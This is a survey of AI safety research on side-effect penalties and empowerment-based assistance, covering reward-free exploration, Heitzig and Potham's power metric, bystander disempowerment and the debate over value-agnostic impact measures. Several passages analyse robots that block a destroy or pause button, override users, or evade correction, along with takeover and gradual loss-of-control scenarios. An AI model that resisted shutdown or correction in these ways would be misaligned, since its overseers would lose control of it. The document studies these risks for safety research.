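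Preparing for a finite list of goals takes much less exploration than preparing for every possible goal. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a method whose required exploration grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For 1,000 candidates, that factor is about 7, although the bounds also differ in how they depend on H. For larger worlds, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) shows that the exploration required need not depend on the number of states if both the rewards and the world's transitions are linear in known features. If only the optimal values are linear, it can grow exponentially.

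To achieve full coverage, Jin and colleagues' method gives the agent a goal for each state and time step, which is to be in that state at that time. Once the agent can get there, it tries random actions. It skips only states that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability. In a room with a vase, it would learn to reach states where the vase is broken and then try random actions there. This does no harm in the theory because every episode starts from the same distribution of states, in which the vase is usually whole. In a real room, breaking the vase once would make the states with an intact vase permanently unreachable.

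Because the exploration needed grows only logarithmically with the number of goals, a designer who can name 1,000 goals that matter may be able to skip much of the exploration and avoid some of the damage it causes.

### Tests that always start afresh

Tests of zero-shot agents also reset the environment before each task. In Ollivier's objective, the starting state s₀ doesn't depend on what the agent did in its previous task. Frans and colleagues started their robot in the center of the maze in each evaluation. A robot that broke a vase on its way to the desk would get full marks for the desk task, and could then get full marks for the flower task because that test would begin with a new vase.

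A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a goal distribution prevents damage. To test this, researchers would have to start each task in the state where the last one ended. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's test on unseen goals came close to this, because the agent learned its true goal only after ten steps of other work.

The benchmarks show which goals an agent learns to pursue well, and this affects any penalty that uses the agent's own value estimates. In the vase example with three equally weighted goals, suppose the robot trained on few tasks like arranging flowers, so it can achieve only a fraction k of what a perfect agent could on the flower goal. If it estimates its own ability accurately, it values that goal at k while the vase is intact. Walking around the vase then scores (k + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, while walking through still scores 2/3, so the robot breaks the vase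 if k is below 0.2.

The designer in this case gave the flowers a third of the weight, but the training distribution reduced their influence to less than a fifteenth. Similarly, if a penalty was based on the abilities of the maze agent trained only on goals, and weighted locations and paths equally, it would still be far larger for losing a location than for losing a path.

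## Preserving people's options instead of the agent's

A robot that performs well on every goal can still preserve its own options instead of people's, because most of the scores so far measure what the robot itself can do. Suppose a workshop has one key, and a robot leaving the workshop can carry the key away or hang it on a hook by the door. If it keeps the key, it can be inside again in one step, which is worth 0.9 at γ = 0.9. If it hangs up the key, it has to take it back first, so the value falls to 0.81. For a person at the door, being inside is worth 0 while the robot has the key and 0.81 once the key is on the hook. If all the goals concern getting into the workshop, a robot that preserves its own options keeps the key however those goals are weighted.

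People and robots also differ in strength, size and knowledge. A robot that can lift a heavy bookcase loses almost no options by leaving one in a hallway, but a person may be stuck behind it. A designer can avoid this mismatch by measuring the person's options directly. That requires a model of what the person can do, and the designer still has to decide which of the person's possible goals count.

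### Empowering a person

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a person's empowerment, weighted by a coefficient, to an assistant's ordinary reward. The assistant never has to learn what the person wants. In the paper's illustration, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place, so opening B and C gives the person as many options as opening all four. A small robot that counted its own options would also open A.

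They compared this method with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the person's moves. A simulated person headed straight for a randomly placed goal in a grid, but blocks that only the assistant could move trapped the person in a corner or in the center. To score a position, the empowering assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end positions of the person and the blocks. The table gives success rates over 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

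| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

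Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more information about the goal, so it left the block there. When every cell was a candidate, the inferring assistant considered roughly the same goals as the empowering one, so the set of goals doesn't explain the difference in success. The inferring assistant acted on an uncertain guess, while the empowering one kept the other cells reachable, though this made the trip slower. The test suited empowerment in one respect, because it placed goals at random and empowerment counts every position equally.

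Du and colleagues also tested their method on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each player shared the controls with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to steady the lander, which made it easier to steer. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control with it, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

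The bonus had to stay small because, with a larger coefficient, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a lander has more options in the air than on the ground. Landing reduces the options that the bonus rewards, and so do many other things people want.

### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, worked out a case in which maximizing a person's empowerment also helps the person get what they want. They use a variant called effective empowerment:

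Effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. Ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways a person could act, while this version uses the person's actual behavior, which therefore sets the weights on outcomes. This excludes many outcomes that nobody pursues, but it can also exclude outcomes the person has given up on. For example, if someone has stopped trying a locked door, the assistant has little reason to unlock it.

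Myers and colleagues estimate how many times more likely each later state becomes once the person's action is known, and train the assistant using the logarithm of that ratio as its reward. They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it inferred the cook's reward function. With Du and colleagues' method, which rewards the spread of outcomes, the pair earned 5, and they did no better than with a random assistant in any of the three kitchens tested.

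The theorem concerns a person whose reward function comes from a known distribution. Each reward function divides a fixed total among the states, up to a constant, and every possible division is equally likely. In mathematical terms, the rewards are uniform over a simplex. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably. If the person can also reach every state eventually, then for γ close enough to 1,

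Average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

With β = 1 and an effective empowerment of 0.01 (in natural-log units), the average total reward is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the empowerment doubles this minimum to 0.54.

The proof uses the fact that, over a long horizon, an action provides information about the eventual state only by revealing which reward function the person is pursuing. The information about the state therefore can't exceed the information about the reward function. The stakes limit how much an action reveals about the reward function. If all actions lead to similar rewards, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random and the choice reveals little, so an informative choice means that the person has something to gain.

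The guarantee is a minimum, so an assistant can raise it without raising the reward the person gets. The proof also assumes that the long-run mix of states doesn't depend on where the person starts. The proof therefore doesn't cover permanent losses like a broken vase, which are the main concern of research on side effects.

The most important assumption is that goals are uniformly distributed, so every state is equally likely to matter. Myers and colleagues write that for other distributions, the objective needs a correction term that favors states people are more likely to want. They do not give the term's form, and an assistant would need some knowledge of what people want to calculate it. The method was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

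Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard shows what can happen without the correction. It gives a person more empowerment but achieves none of their goals. The uniform distribution gives the switch patterns as much weight as any other states, whether or not real people value them. Myers and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but an assistant should not obstruct a family that wants a child.

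### A metric built from goals

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals the person can attain. For a goal g, which is a set of acceptable states, they define the person's attainment capability as

C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ times the expected value of C_g at the next state

If the person can never reach the goal, C_g is 0. Otherwise it is the chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. The expectation uses the robot's actual behavior and a model of how the person would act if they wanted g, including mistakes. The person's power is then

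Power(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1

Heitzig and Potham first published this formula in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), where they chose parts of it for convenience. In their 2026 paper, they prove that only this form satisfies a list of requirements.

| Requirement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike, and attaining any goal better means more power. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which gives more power, and unattainable goals add nothing. | Power depends on a sum of f(C_g) over the goals |
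| Power rises if a less attainable goal becomes harder and a more attainable one becomes easier by the same amount | f curves upward |
| An equal delay to every goal never changes which of two situations gives more power | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
| Power from unrelated activities adds up | The sum goes inside a logarithm |

To illustrate the last requirement, suppose a person can cook any of four meals and, independently, plant any of eight flowers. The 32 possible combinations amount to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits from cooking and 3 bits from planting.

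The requirements determine less about the capability C_g itself. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the discounted chance as the simplest formula that fit, and they prefer ζ = 2 for its symmetry. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If chance picks one of the eight whatever the person does, the sum is 8 · (1/8)² = 1/8, so the person has −3 bits.

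The requirement that all listed goals count equally leaves the metric open to the splitting problem. The requirement about less attainable goals is also open to dispute. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 10% chance of attaining another, ignoring delays. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A robot that made the first goal certain and the second impossible would raise the sum to 1. A plain average would be the same in both situations, but this metric is higher when the person loses the less likely goal, which may be the one they care about most.

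Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot wasn't given the goal, and its list of possible goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Moving away matters because a robot standing in the doorway would block the person from every cell behind it.

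### How many options to offer

More options do not always mean more power under this metric, because the person may choose the wrong one. Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the intended option with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so

Power = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [e^β/(e^β + k − 1)]

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

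k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. Empowerment, which ignores mistakes, keeps rising with the number of options.

| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

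At the best menu size for β = 3, the person gets the wrong item almost half the time. With ζ = 2, the robot lengthens the menu for a more careful person until the success rate is again close to one half. With ζ = 3, it would stop at nine or ten options, and the person would succeed about 70% of the time.

The result also depends on the assumption that someone might want any of the options. If only five of the 19 lead to anything the person would ever want, the other 14 reduce the chance of success from 83% to 53%. The metric still rises by 0.6 bits, because the list gives those 14 goals full weight.

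Modeling human mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong one of two commands 10% of the time, with γ = 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, each goal has an attainment capability of 0.89. If it asks once whether the person is sure, and starts over when the answers disagree, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. The robot would also commit in advance to predictable responses, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

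### Pausing and destroying the robot

An agent that preserves its own options usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. The robot that Heitzig and Potham analyze has such a reason only if switching it off would reduce people's power. It can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button gives the person another yes-or-no choice, worth one bit of power. Apart from the buttons, the person has y bits of power while the robot is helping and x bits without it. At each opportunity, the robot assigns probability p to the person pausing it and probability q to the person destroying it.

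The pause button adds one bit at all times but costs d = y − x bits whenever the robot is paused. If x and y are both large, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to having neither button when

p · γ · d < 1

Here γ is the robot's own discount factor for people's future power. Destruction costs the same help, but permanently. The robot therefore enables the destroy button as well only if

q · γ · (1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

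If the robot's help is worth 10 bits and γ = 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button enabled when p is below about 10%, but it blocks the destroy button unless q is below about 0.1%. Heitzig and Potham calculated the limit for pausing numerically with x = 90 and y = 100 and found about 1/11, close to the approximation. For most combinations of the parameters, the robot lets the person pause it but not destroy it.

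The more helpful the robot estimates it is, the less willing it is to be paused. If it estimates that its help is worth 20 bits, the limit on p drops to about 5%. This estimate depends on the list of goals. Suppose the help is really worth 3 bits, so the robot tolerates pausing up to a probability of about 34%. If we add seven useless switches that work only while the robot is on, and count each of their 128 patterns as something the person might want, the estimate rises to 10 bits and the limit falls to 10%. A pause button still counts for only one bit, so adding trivial goals to the list can lead the robot to disable it.

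Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan for a small chance that it will break down or begin working against people. That would give it a reason to make people less dependent on its help, which would reduce d.

### Several people

With more than one person, the designer also has to decide how much each person's options count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues begin with a probability distribution over value functions that others might have. When the robot finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward of

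α · γ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s)

α is called the caring coefficient. Two value functions with a probability of one half each could belong to two people, or to one person who might want either of two things, and the formula treats these cases alike. The people can have different abilities from the robot's, and their value functions can allow for imperfect choices.

One of their experiments resembles the workshop with one key. Two simulated agents each need the key to build a box, and the second follows a fixed plan. The first learns from its own reward plus α times the second's reward.

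| Weight α on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on the way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so even a small weight on the second agent is enough to make it return the key. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and spares the second agent a loss of 8, so it does this only when the weight is above 1.

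The agent's behavior also depends on how it combines people's values. In another of their examples, an agent has to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with. If it maximizes the average value, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximizes the lowest value, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

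Weighting one person heavily can harm someone else. In a third example, an agent is upset when others walk through its garden. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where a realistic distribution over value functions would come from and how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales.

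Measuring everyone's power in bits gives Heitzig and Potham a common scale. They combine the bits with a formula that gives priority to people who have little power:

Group power = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

Here I_h is the power of person h, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 4 bits each have a group power of 3 bits. If one has 7 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 8 bits, but the group power is 0.98 bits.

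The formula also protects a person's last choice, up to a point. Suppose two people have one bit each, and the robot could take away one person's bit to give the other more power. With ξ = 1, no gain for the second person would justify this, but large enough gains for two others would. In general, the formula protects a person against any gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. Protecting one person against gains for a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

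### Harm to bystanders

Most assistants will serve a particular user, and their objective may give no weight to other people nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using Disempower-Grid, a set of 5-by-5 gridworlds that contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to a goal and get a new goal at a random position when they arrive.

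The researchers trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They then added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode and compared it with the total when the assistant acted at random, counting any decrease as disempowerment. They tested four kinds of assistant, each in 100 randomly generated layouts. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

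| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but significantly different results when it could move any box. Greater ability did not always lead to more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to hinder the bystander by accident.

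The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One, which could only push boxes, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a layout where a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, the assistant left the box in place because the user never had a goal there.

An assistant that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user was nearby, especially if it was trained to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant trained on empowerment had less to gain from freezing, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The 27% rate may also be low partly because the trained assistant was compared with one that acts at random, which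 sometimes freezes the bystander too and so lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet.

These percentages don't estimate how often assistants harm bystanders in general. The program that generated the layouts boxed in the user and kept other boxes off the bystander's initial route, so the user needed help and the bystander usually had options to lose. The measure also counts only the positions the bystander can influence within three steps, whether or not the bystander wants to be there.

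Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only assistant in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Because the sum weights both people equally, a large gain for the user can still outweigh a loss for the bystander. The researchers did not test a formula that gives priority to whoever has less power.

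## Can a goal distribution that ignores human values protect them?

Measuring people's options directly still leaves the designer to decide which of their possible goals to count. The most ambitious answer is that the choice hardly matters. Turner told Filan on AXRP that an agent could be unaware of the goal it should eventually pursue and "still come out on top in a sense." In the dissertation, Turner expresses the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. This argument needs three premises:

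1. An action that destroys value for the true goal usually lowers what is attainable for many other goals.
2. The chosen distribution gives enough weight to those other goals.
3. What the agent could achieve rises and falls with what people could achieve.

If all three hold, a robot that preserves its options for arbitrary goals also preserves people's ability to get what they want.

### Harms that few goals register

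Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, proved a weak version of the first premise in 2018. He showed that if an action changes how well an agent can pursue its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could pursue at least one other goal. But the proof covers the infinitely many goals that a computer program could express, and a single affected goal may have almost no weight among them.

Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a harm that would not count as one under most goals. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water is in its way. The fastest way across is to kick the bucket into the pool. If the owner just wants a bucket of water, the robot can refill it afterward. If someone has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, replacing it takes a lot of work. If the water is from a late husband's last bath, nothing can replace it.

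A commenter defended using arbitrary goals on economic grounds. Many goals require the water only as a means to an end, so losing it sets each of these goals back by roughly the cost of replacing it. The penalty is therefore larger for losing an expensive mixture than a cheap one, even if the designer knows nothing about human preferences.

To illustrate with invented numbers how much this defense protects, suppose the penalty is the average loss over all goals, γ is 0.99, and each goal that needs the water is worth 1 while the bucket is standing.

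| Contents of the bucket | Goals that need them | Steps to replace them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | 10% | 3 | 0.003 |
| Water balanced for an industrial process | 10% | 30 | 0.026 |
| Water from the husband's last bath | 0.1% | Irreplaceable | 0.001 |

The penalty is higher for the industrial water than for the ordinary water, as it should be. But it is lowest for the bathwater, because almost no goals other than the owner's involve it. Adding goals about exact molecules wouldn't help, since each bucket holds a unique set of molecules and the robot would then have a reason to protect every bucket.

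Turner replies that real catastrophes, unlike the bathwater, destroy things that almost any goal needs, such as resources, working equipment or the planet. This is plausible and fits the gridworld results, in which penalties based on random goals prevented damage that affected a large share of the states. But his reply limits the premise to large, general harms, and many of the side effects this field set out to prevent are small and specific.

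### Goals that nobody holds

Even if a harm affects many goals, most of the distribution's weight may be on goals that benefit from the same action. Suppose a wheeled robot can pave over a garden. Goals that concern the plants have 1% of the weight, and paving lowers their value from 1 to 0. The other 99% is on goals nobody cares about, such as reaching various positions in the house and yard. Paving raises the value of each by 0.02, because the robot can get around faster. The weighted average rises by about 0.01, so a robot that maximizes it paves the garden.

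Comparing each goal with its own baseline, as AUP does, keeps the gains from canceling the losses. Paving then draws a penalty of 0.01 for the plants and about 0.02 for the faster travel, or about 0.03 in total. But if oiling the robot's wheels raises the value of every goal by 0.04, it draws a penalty of 0.04. The penalty would then discourage oiling the wheels more than destroying the garden. If the penalty counts only losses, oiling draws no penalty and paving draws 0.01. This ranks the two actions correctly but does little to deter paving. Strengthening the penalty to protect the garden would also strengthen it for every trivial loss in the other 99% of goals.

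Choosing goals that refer to people isn't enough to protect human values either. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, a reader imagined an agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. If the goals concern only how people appear to behave, the replacement doesn't affect how well any of them can be achieved.

Turner and colleagues suggest that existing penalties produce behavior that is "reasonably insensitive" to the exact distribution. They present this as their view and call for more theory. Such a theory would have to rule out cases like the garden example, where an action helps most of the listed goals but ruins the few that matter.

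### Abilities that only people lose

Turner's 2018 proposal used the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's. But an agent can keep its abilities while people lose theirs, as when a robot keeps the only key to a workshop. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, another of Turner's essays, describes a more extreme case, in which a psychologically traumatic event leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect any other agents, including trout and AI systems.

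Turner uses the example of trauma to argue that the damage isn't specific to human values. Traumatized people also become worse at making red cubes, looking at blue things and staying alive. This supports the premise that serious harms affect many goals at once, but only if we measure people's abilities. A robot could traumatize people without changing its own abilities, in which case a penalty on changes in the robot's abilities would be zero.

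One reply is that the penalty does apply to trauma if people would switch off a robot that had traumatized them, because being switched off lowers what the robot can achieve later. This works only if people notice the harm, can tell what caused it and are still able to respond.

It also discourages useful actions. A commenter on TurnTrout's post worried that almost anything unfamiliar would make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. If a new but helpful action raises that chance by 2%, goals worth about 1 lose 0.02 each, which is 20 times the average loss from kicking over the irreplaceable bathwater.

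Turner's later summary of the 2018 argument relies less on the proxy. Turner writes that unless an agent has an "evil" goal, its only reason to hurt people is to become better able to achieve its own goals. Penalizing the agent for becoming more able should remove that reason, whatever people value. This argument works better for takeover than for accidents, since a robot that breaks a vase on its way to the desk isn't trying to gain power.

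A robot that could fulfill any request is useful only to people who can still make requests of it. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes its own options may travel so far away that people can no longer easily reach and correct it.

### The dispute over value-agnostic measures

These cases are part of a longer dispute about whether an impact measure can be value-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about human preferences. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. In an example Filan had already given, a butterfly's wingbeat may change all of next year's weather, but nobody would want to count that as a side effect, while deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should count. Both change the weather enormously, and the main difference is that people care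 about where the hurricane goes.

A commenter on TurnTrout's post argued that it is hard for a measure to be independent of values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do something useful. Meeting any two of these requirements is easy. For example, if completing the task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction meets the first two, but the agent never does anything.

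In a related debate about what impact measures should achieve, a critic brought up AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that its victory would have been a catastrophe. A measure that includes no information about human values gives no basis for allowing AlphaGo while forbidding real catastrophes.

Turner replied that people can still switch the program off and go on playing, so they have lost little ability to get what they want. Turner thinks human goals do not have the form "this must never happen even once." The critics answered that some might, such as the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that this goal is absolute, since people would still want as little suffering as possible after the first instance. So Turner's position does depend on a claim about human values,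 namely that people care mostly about outcomes they can recover from.

Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said nobody had yet produced one. Another participant described a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems make the world change faster and faster, people come to depend on them for everything, and eventually nobody understands enough to choose a direction. It isn't clear that each step has a larger impact than the help people wanted from these systems. Turner replied that limiting how far each agent can push the world would at least slow the process. That helps only if many small pushes don't add up to a large one, which Turner listed as a property a good measure should have, not one that AUP had been shown to have.

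Turner and Armstrong came closer to agreement about the bucket. Turner first replied that the robot would walk around it, since kicking it changes the value of most goals, and that leaving it alone carries no real risk. Armstrong answered that a robot must sometimes kick the bucket. Nearly every action is irreversible for some possible goal, so a robot that avoids all such actions can't do anything.

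Krakovna then restated the objection, saying that a value-agnostic measure gives the same penalty for kicking a bucket whether or not it has sentimental value. Turner called this "very cogent" but saw a deeper disagreement about what impact measures need to do. Krakovna's point is hard to answer for everyday side effects. Another commenter noted that later consequences can distinguish some buckets, for example if the water is needed in a nuclear reactor that will otherwise explode, but they don't distinguish the bathwater, whose loss matters only because of one person's feelings about it.

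Krakovna proposed two ways to include preferences. If a fire is burning at the far end of the pool, the designer can weaken the whole penalty so that the robot takes the fastest route. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to the goals that need it. In her view, a measure does not have to be value-agnostic as long as it requires less information than learning human values in full. Armstrong agreed, and added that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact. Turner's concern about power is compatible with this, since a measure might use very little information about values to discourage takeovers and much more to protect a bucket.

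Heitzig and Potham have since returned to the more optimistic position, with the working hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic approach" can make AI systems useful as well as safe. But they hope to derive the set of possible goals from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. The robot would then rely on information about people in general without knowing what a particular person wants. It would probably still give little weight to a widow's attachment to a bucket of bathwater.

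### When the true goal arrives later

If the weights should reflect something about people, the designer must still decide how cautious those weights should make the assistant. Turner and colleagues answer this question with their 2022 model of correction, in which a person reveals the true reward function at a random time and the assistant learns nothing about it before then.

Their everyday examples include an Uber driver who doesn't know the next destination but can wait near many probable customers. Another is an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before people arrive.

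If D is the designer's actual belief about the true reward function, the expected value of a plan has two parts:

Value = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^i R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) · POWER_D(s_t)]

R̄ is the average reward function under D, and t is the time when the assistant learns the true reward function. The sum runs from the start to time t. The first part is the reward the assistant can expect before it learns the true goal. The second part is its average ability to pursue the true goal from the state it is in at time t.

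A designer who knows only the average delay should assume a constant chance p of revelation at each step, equal to 1 divided by that delay. This assumption adds the least to what the designer knows, and it makes the problem much easier to solve because the assistant can follow a fixed rule that depends only on the present state.

An invented example shows how the right amount of caution follows from D and p. A robot can throw out a vase's flowers, but it can't bring them back. With probability q the person wants the flowers, and otherwise an empty vase. Either wish gives a reward of 1 for each step on which it is satisfied, and γ is 0.9. In the model, the robot should keep the flowers when

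q > 0.1/(0.2 + 0.9p)

| Chance of learning the true wish at each step | Keep the flowers if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 9% |

If the person will never say what they want, the robot should follow the more likely wish. If the robot will find out at the next step, it should wait even when only 1 person in 10 wants flowers. The threshold in the last row is 1/11, the same as in the original vase example, where the score is also based on the robot learning the true goal right after it acts.

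The model offers little reason, though, to draw goals without regard to human values. If D gives every state an independent random reward from the same distribution, R̄ is the same in every state. The first part of the formula then can't favor one plan over another, and the robot should maximize only POWER. It would have no reason to do its task, and a designer who assigns a task knows more about the goal than this D assumes.

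AUP combines a specific task reward, which plays the role of R̄, with random auxiliary rewards whose average is unrelated to the task. No single belief about the goal produces both, so the derivation doesn't justify using the random rewards. The case for them has to rest on how well they detect harm.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify. Their experiments also can't show which penalty is best. When they removed the absolute value from AUP, the agent behaved exactly the same in both test worlds. As printed, this variant's formula rewards the agent for lowering its average ability, so the identical results suggest that these worlds are a weak test of a penalty's form.

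The model also assumes that the assistant can't affect whether or when the true goal arrives. A real system might prevent people from correcting it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a way to build goals that don't give a system an incentive to resist correction. The method trains a system on how well each action would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates, so the system gains nothing by resisting an update. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests on language models that write code, the trained systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came.

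### Where better weights could come from

Designers could take auxiliary goals from the tasks that people assign, as Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that a household assistant would learn internal features for the objects in a home, and that combinations of these features could define the auxiliary goals. She thought that good features might make separate weights unnecessary. Both ideas cover what people often ask a robot to do, so they could miss an heirloom that no one ever asks it to touch.

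Human feedback can cover such objects if someone thinks to ask about them. The designer might show the owner two versions of a room, one tidier and one with the heirloom intact, and ask which is better. For a fixed list of goals, such comparisons can show how much weight to give each one. But a house contains thousands of objects, and side effects tend to involve the ones nobody thought to mention.

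In 2019, Shah and co-authors proposed inferring people's preferences from the initial state of the environment, without asking them any questions. People have usually been acting in a room before the robot arrives, so the room's condition is evidence about what they want. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

Suppose the designer gives a 5% chance that the residents care about the vase. Residents who care never break it, while those who don't knock it over on 10% of crossings. If the residents don't care, the vase has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 crossings. By Bayes' rule, finding it intact after 20 crossings raises the chance that they care from 5% to 30%. In the original vase example, a 30% chance is enough to make the robot go around the vase, but a 5% chance is not.

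The strength of this evidence depends on the object's history. A single crossing raises the chance that people care about an object only from 5% to 5.5%, so the method gives little protection to objects that arrived recently. An heirloom in a locked cabinet would have survived whether or not anyone cared about it, so its survival is not evidence that anyone does. The robot also needs a fairly accurate model of how people behave and how easily things break.

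A robot could also keep updating its weights as it watches and talks to people, as in an ordinary assistance game. In the flower example, if q starts at 40% and the robot has a 10% chance per step of learning the person's true wish, it keeps the flowers. If the person then ignores them for a few days and q falls to 30%, the robot throws them out.

That decision is unreliable because the evidence is weak, and the loss is permanent. If the robot can ask and get an answer right away, the threshold drops to 9% and the robot waits. An updating robot is therefore safest when it can ask before doing anything irreversible.

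Heitzig and Potham avoid updating the goal distribution partly because people's goals change and their behavior may not reveal them. A system with a fixed, broad distribution can't become overconfident about those goals, but it also can't learn that someone no longer needs something. Krakovna gave a different reason on AXRP for keeping an explicit impact measure even after a system has learned about preferences. She suggested that a separate term for low impact may be easier for people to inspect than a reward function that mixes everything together.

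### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a criterion that does without weights. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't leave people less able to achieve any goal in the set:

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off), for every goal g in the set

Here V_g is how well people would do if they had goal g and acted on it with their actual abilities. Turner illustrates this with a small game. The person can leave the AI off and choose between donuts and dogs, or switch it on and let it choose between pancakes, donuts and dogs. An AI that always chooses pancakes is excellent for someone who likes pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who prefers dogs. Any fixed choice obstructs someone, so to be non-obstructive for all these goals, the AI would have to let the person's wishes influence the result.

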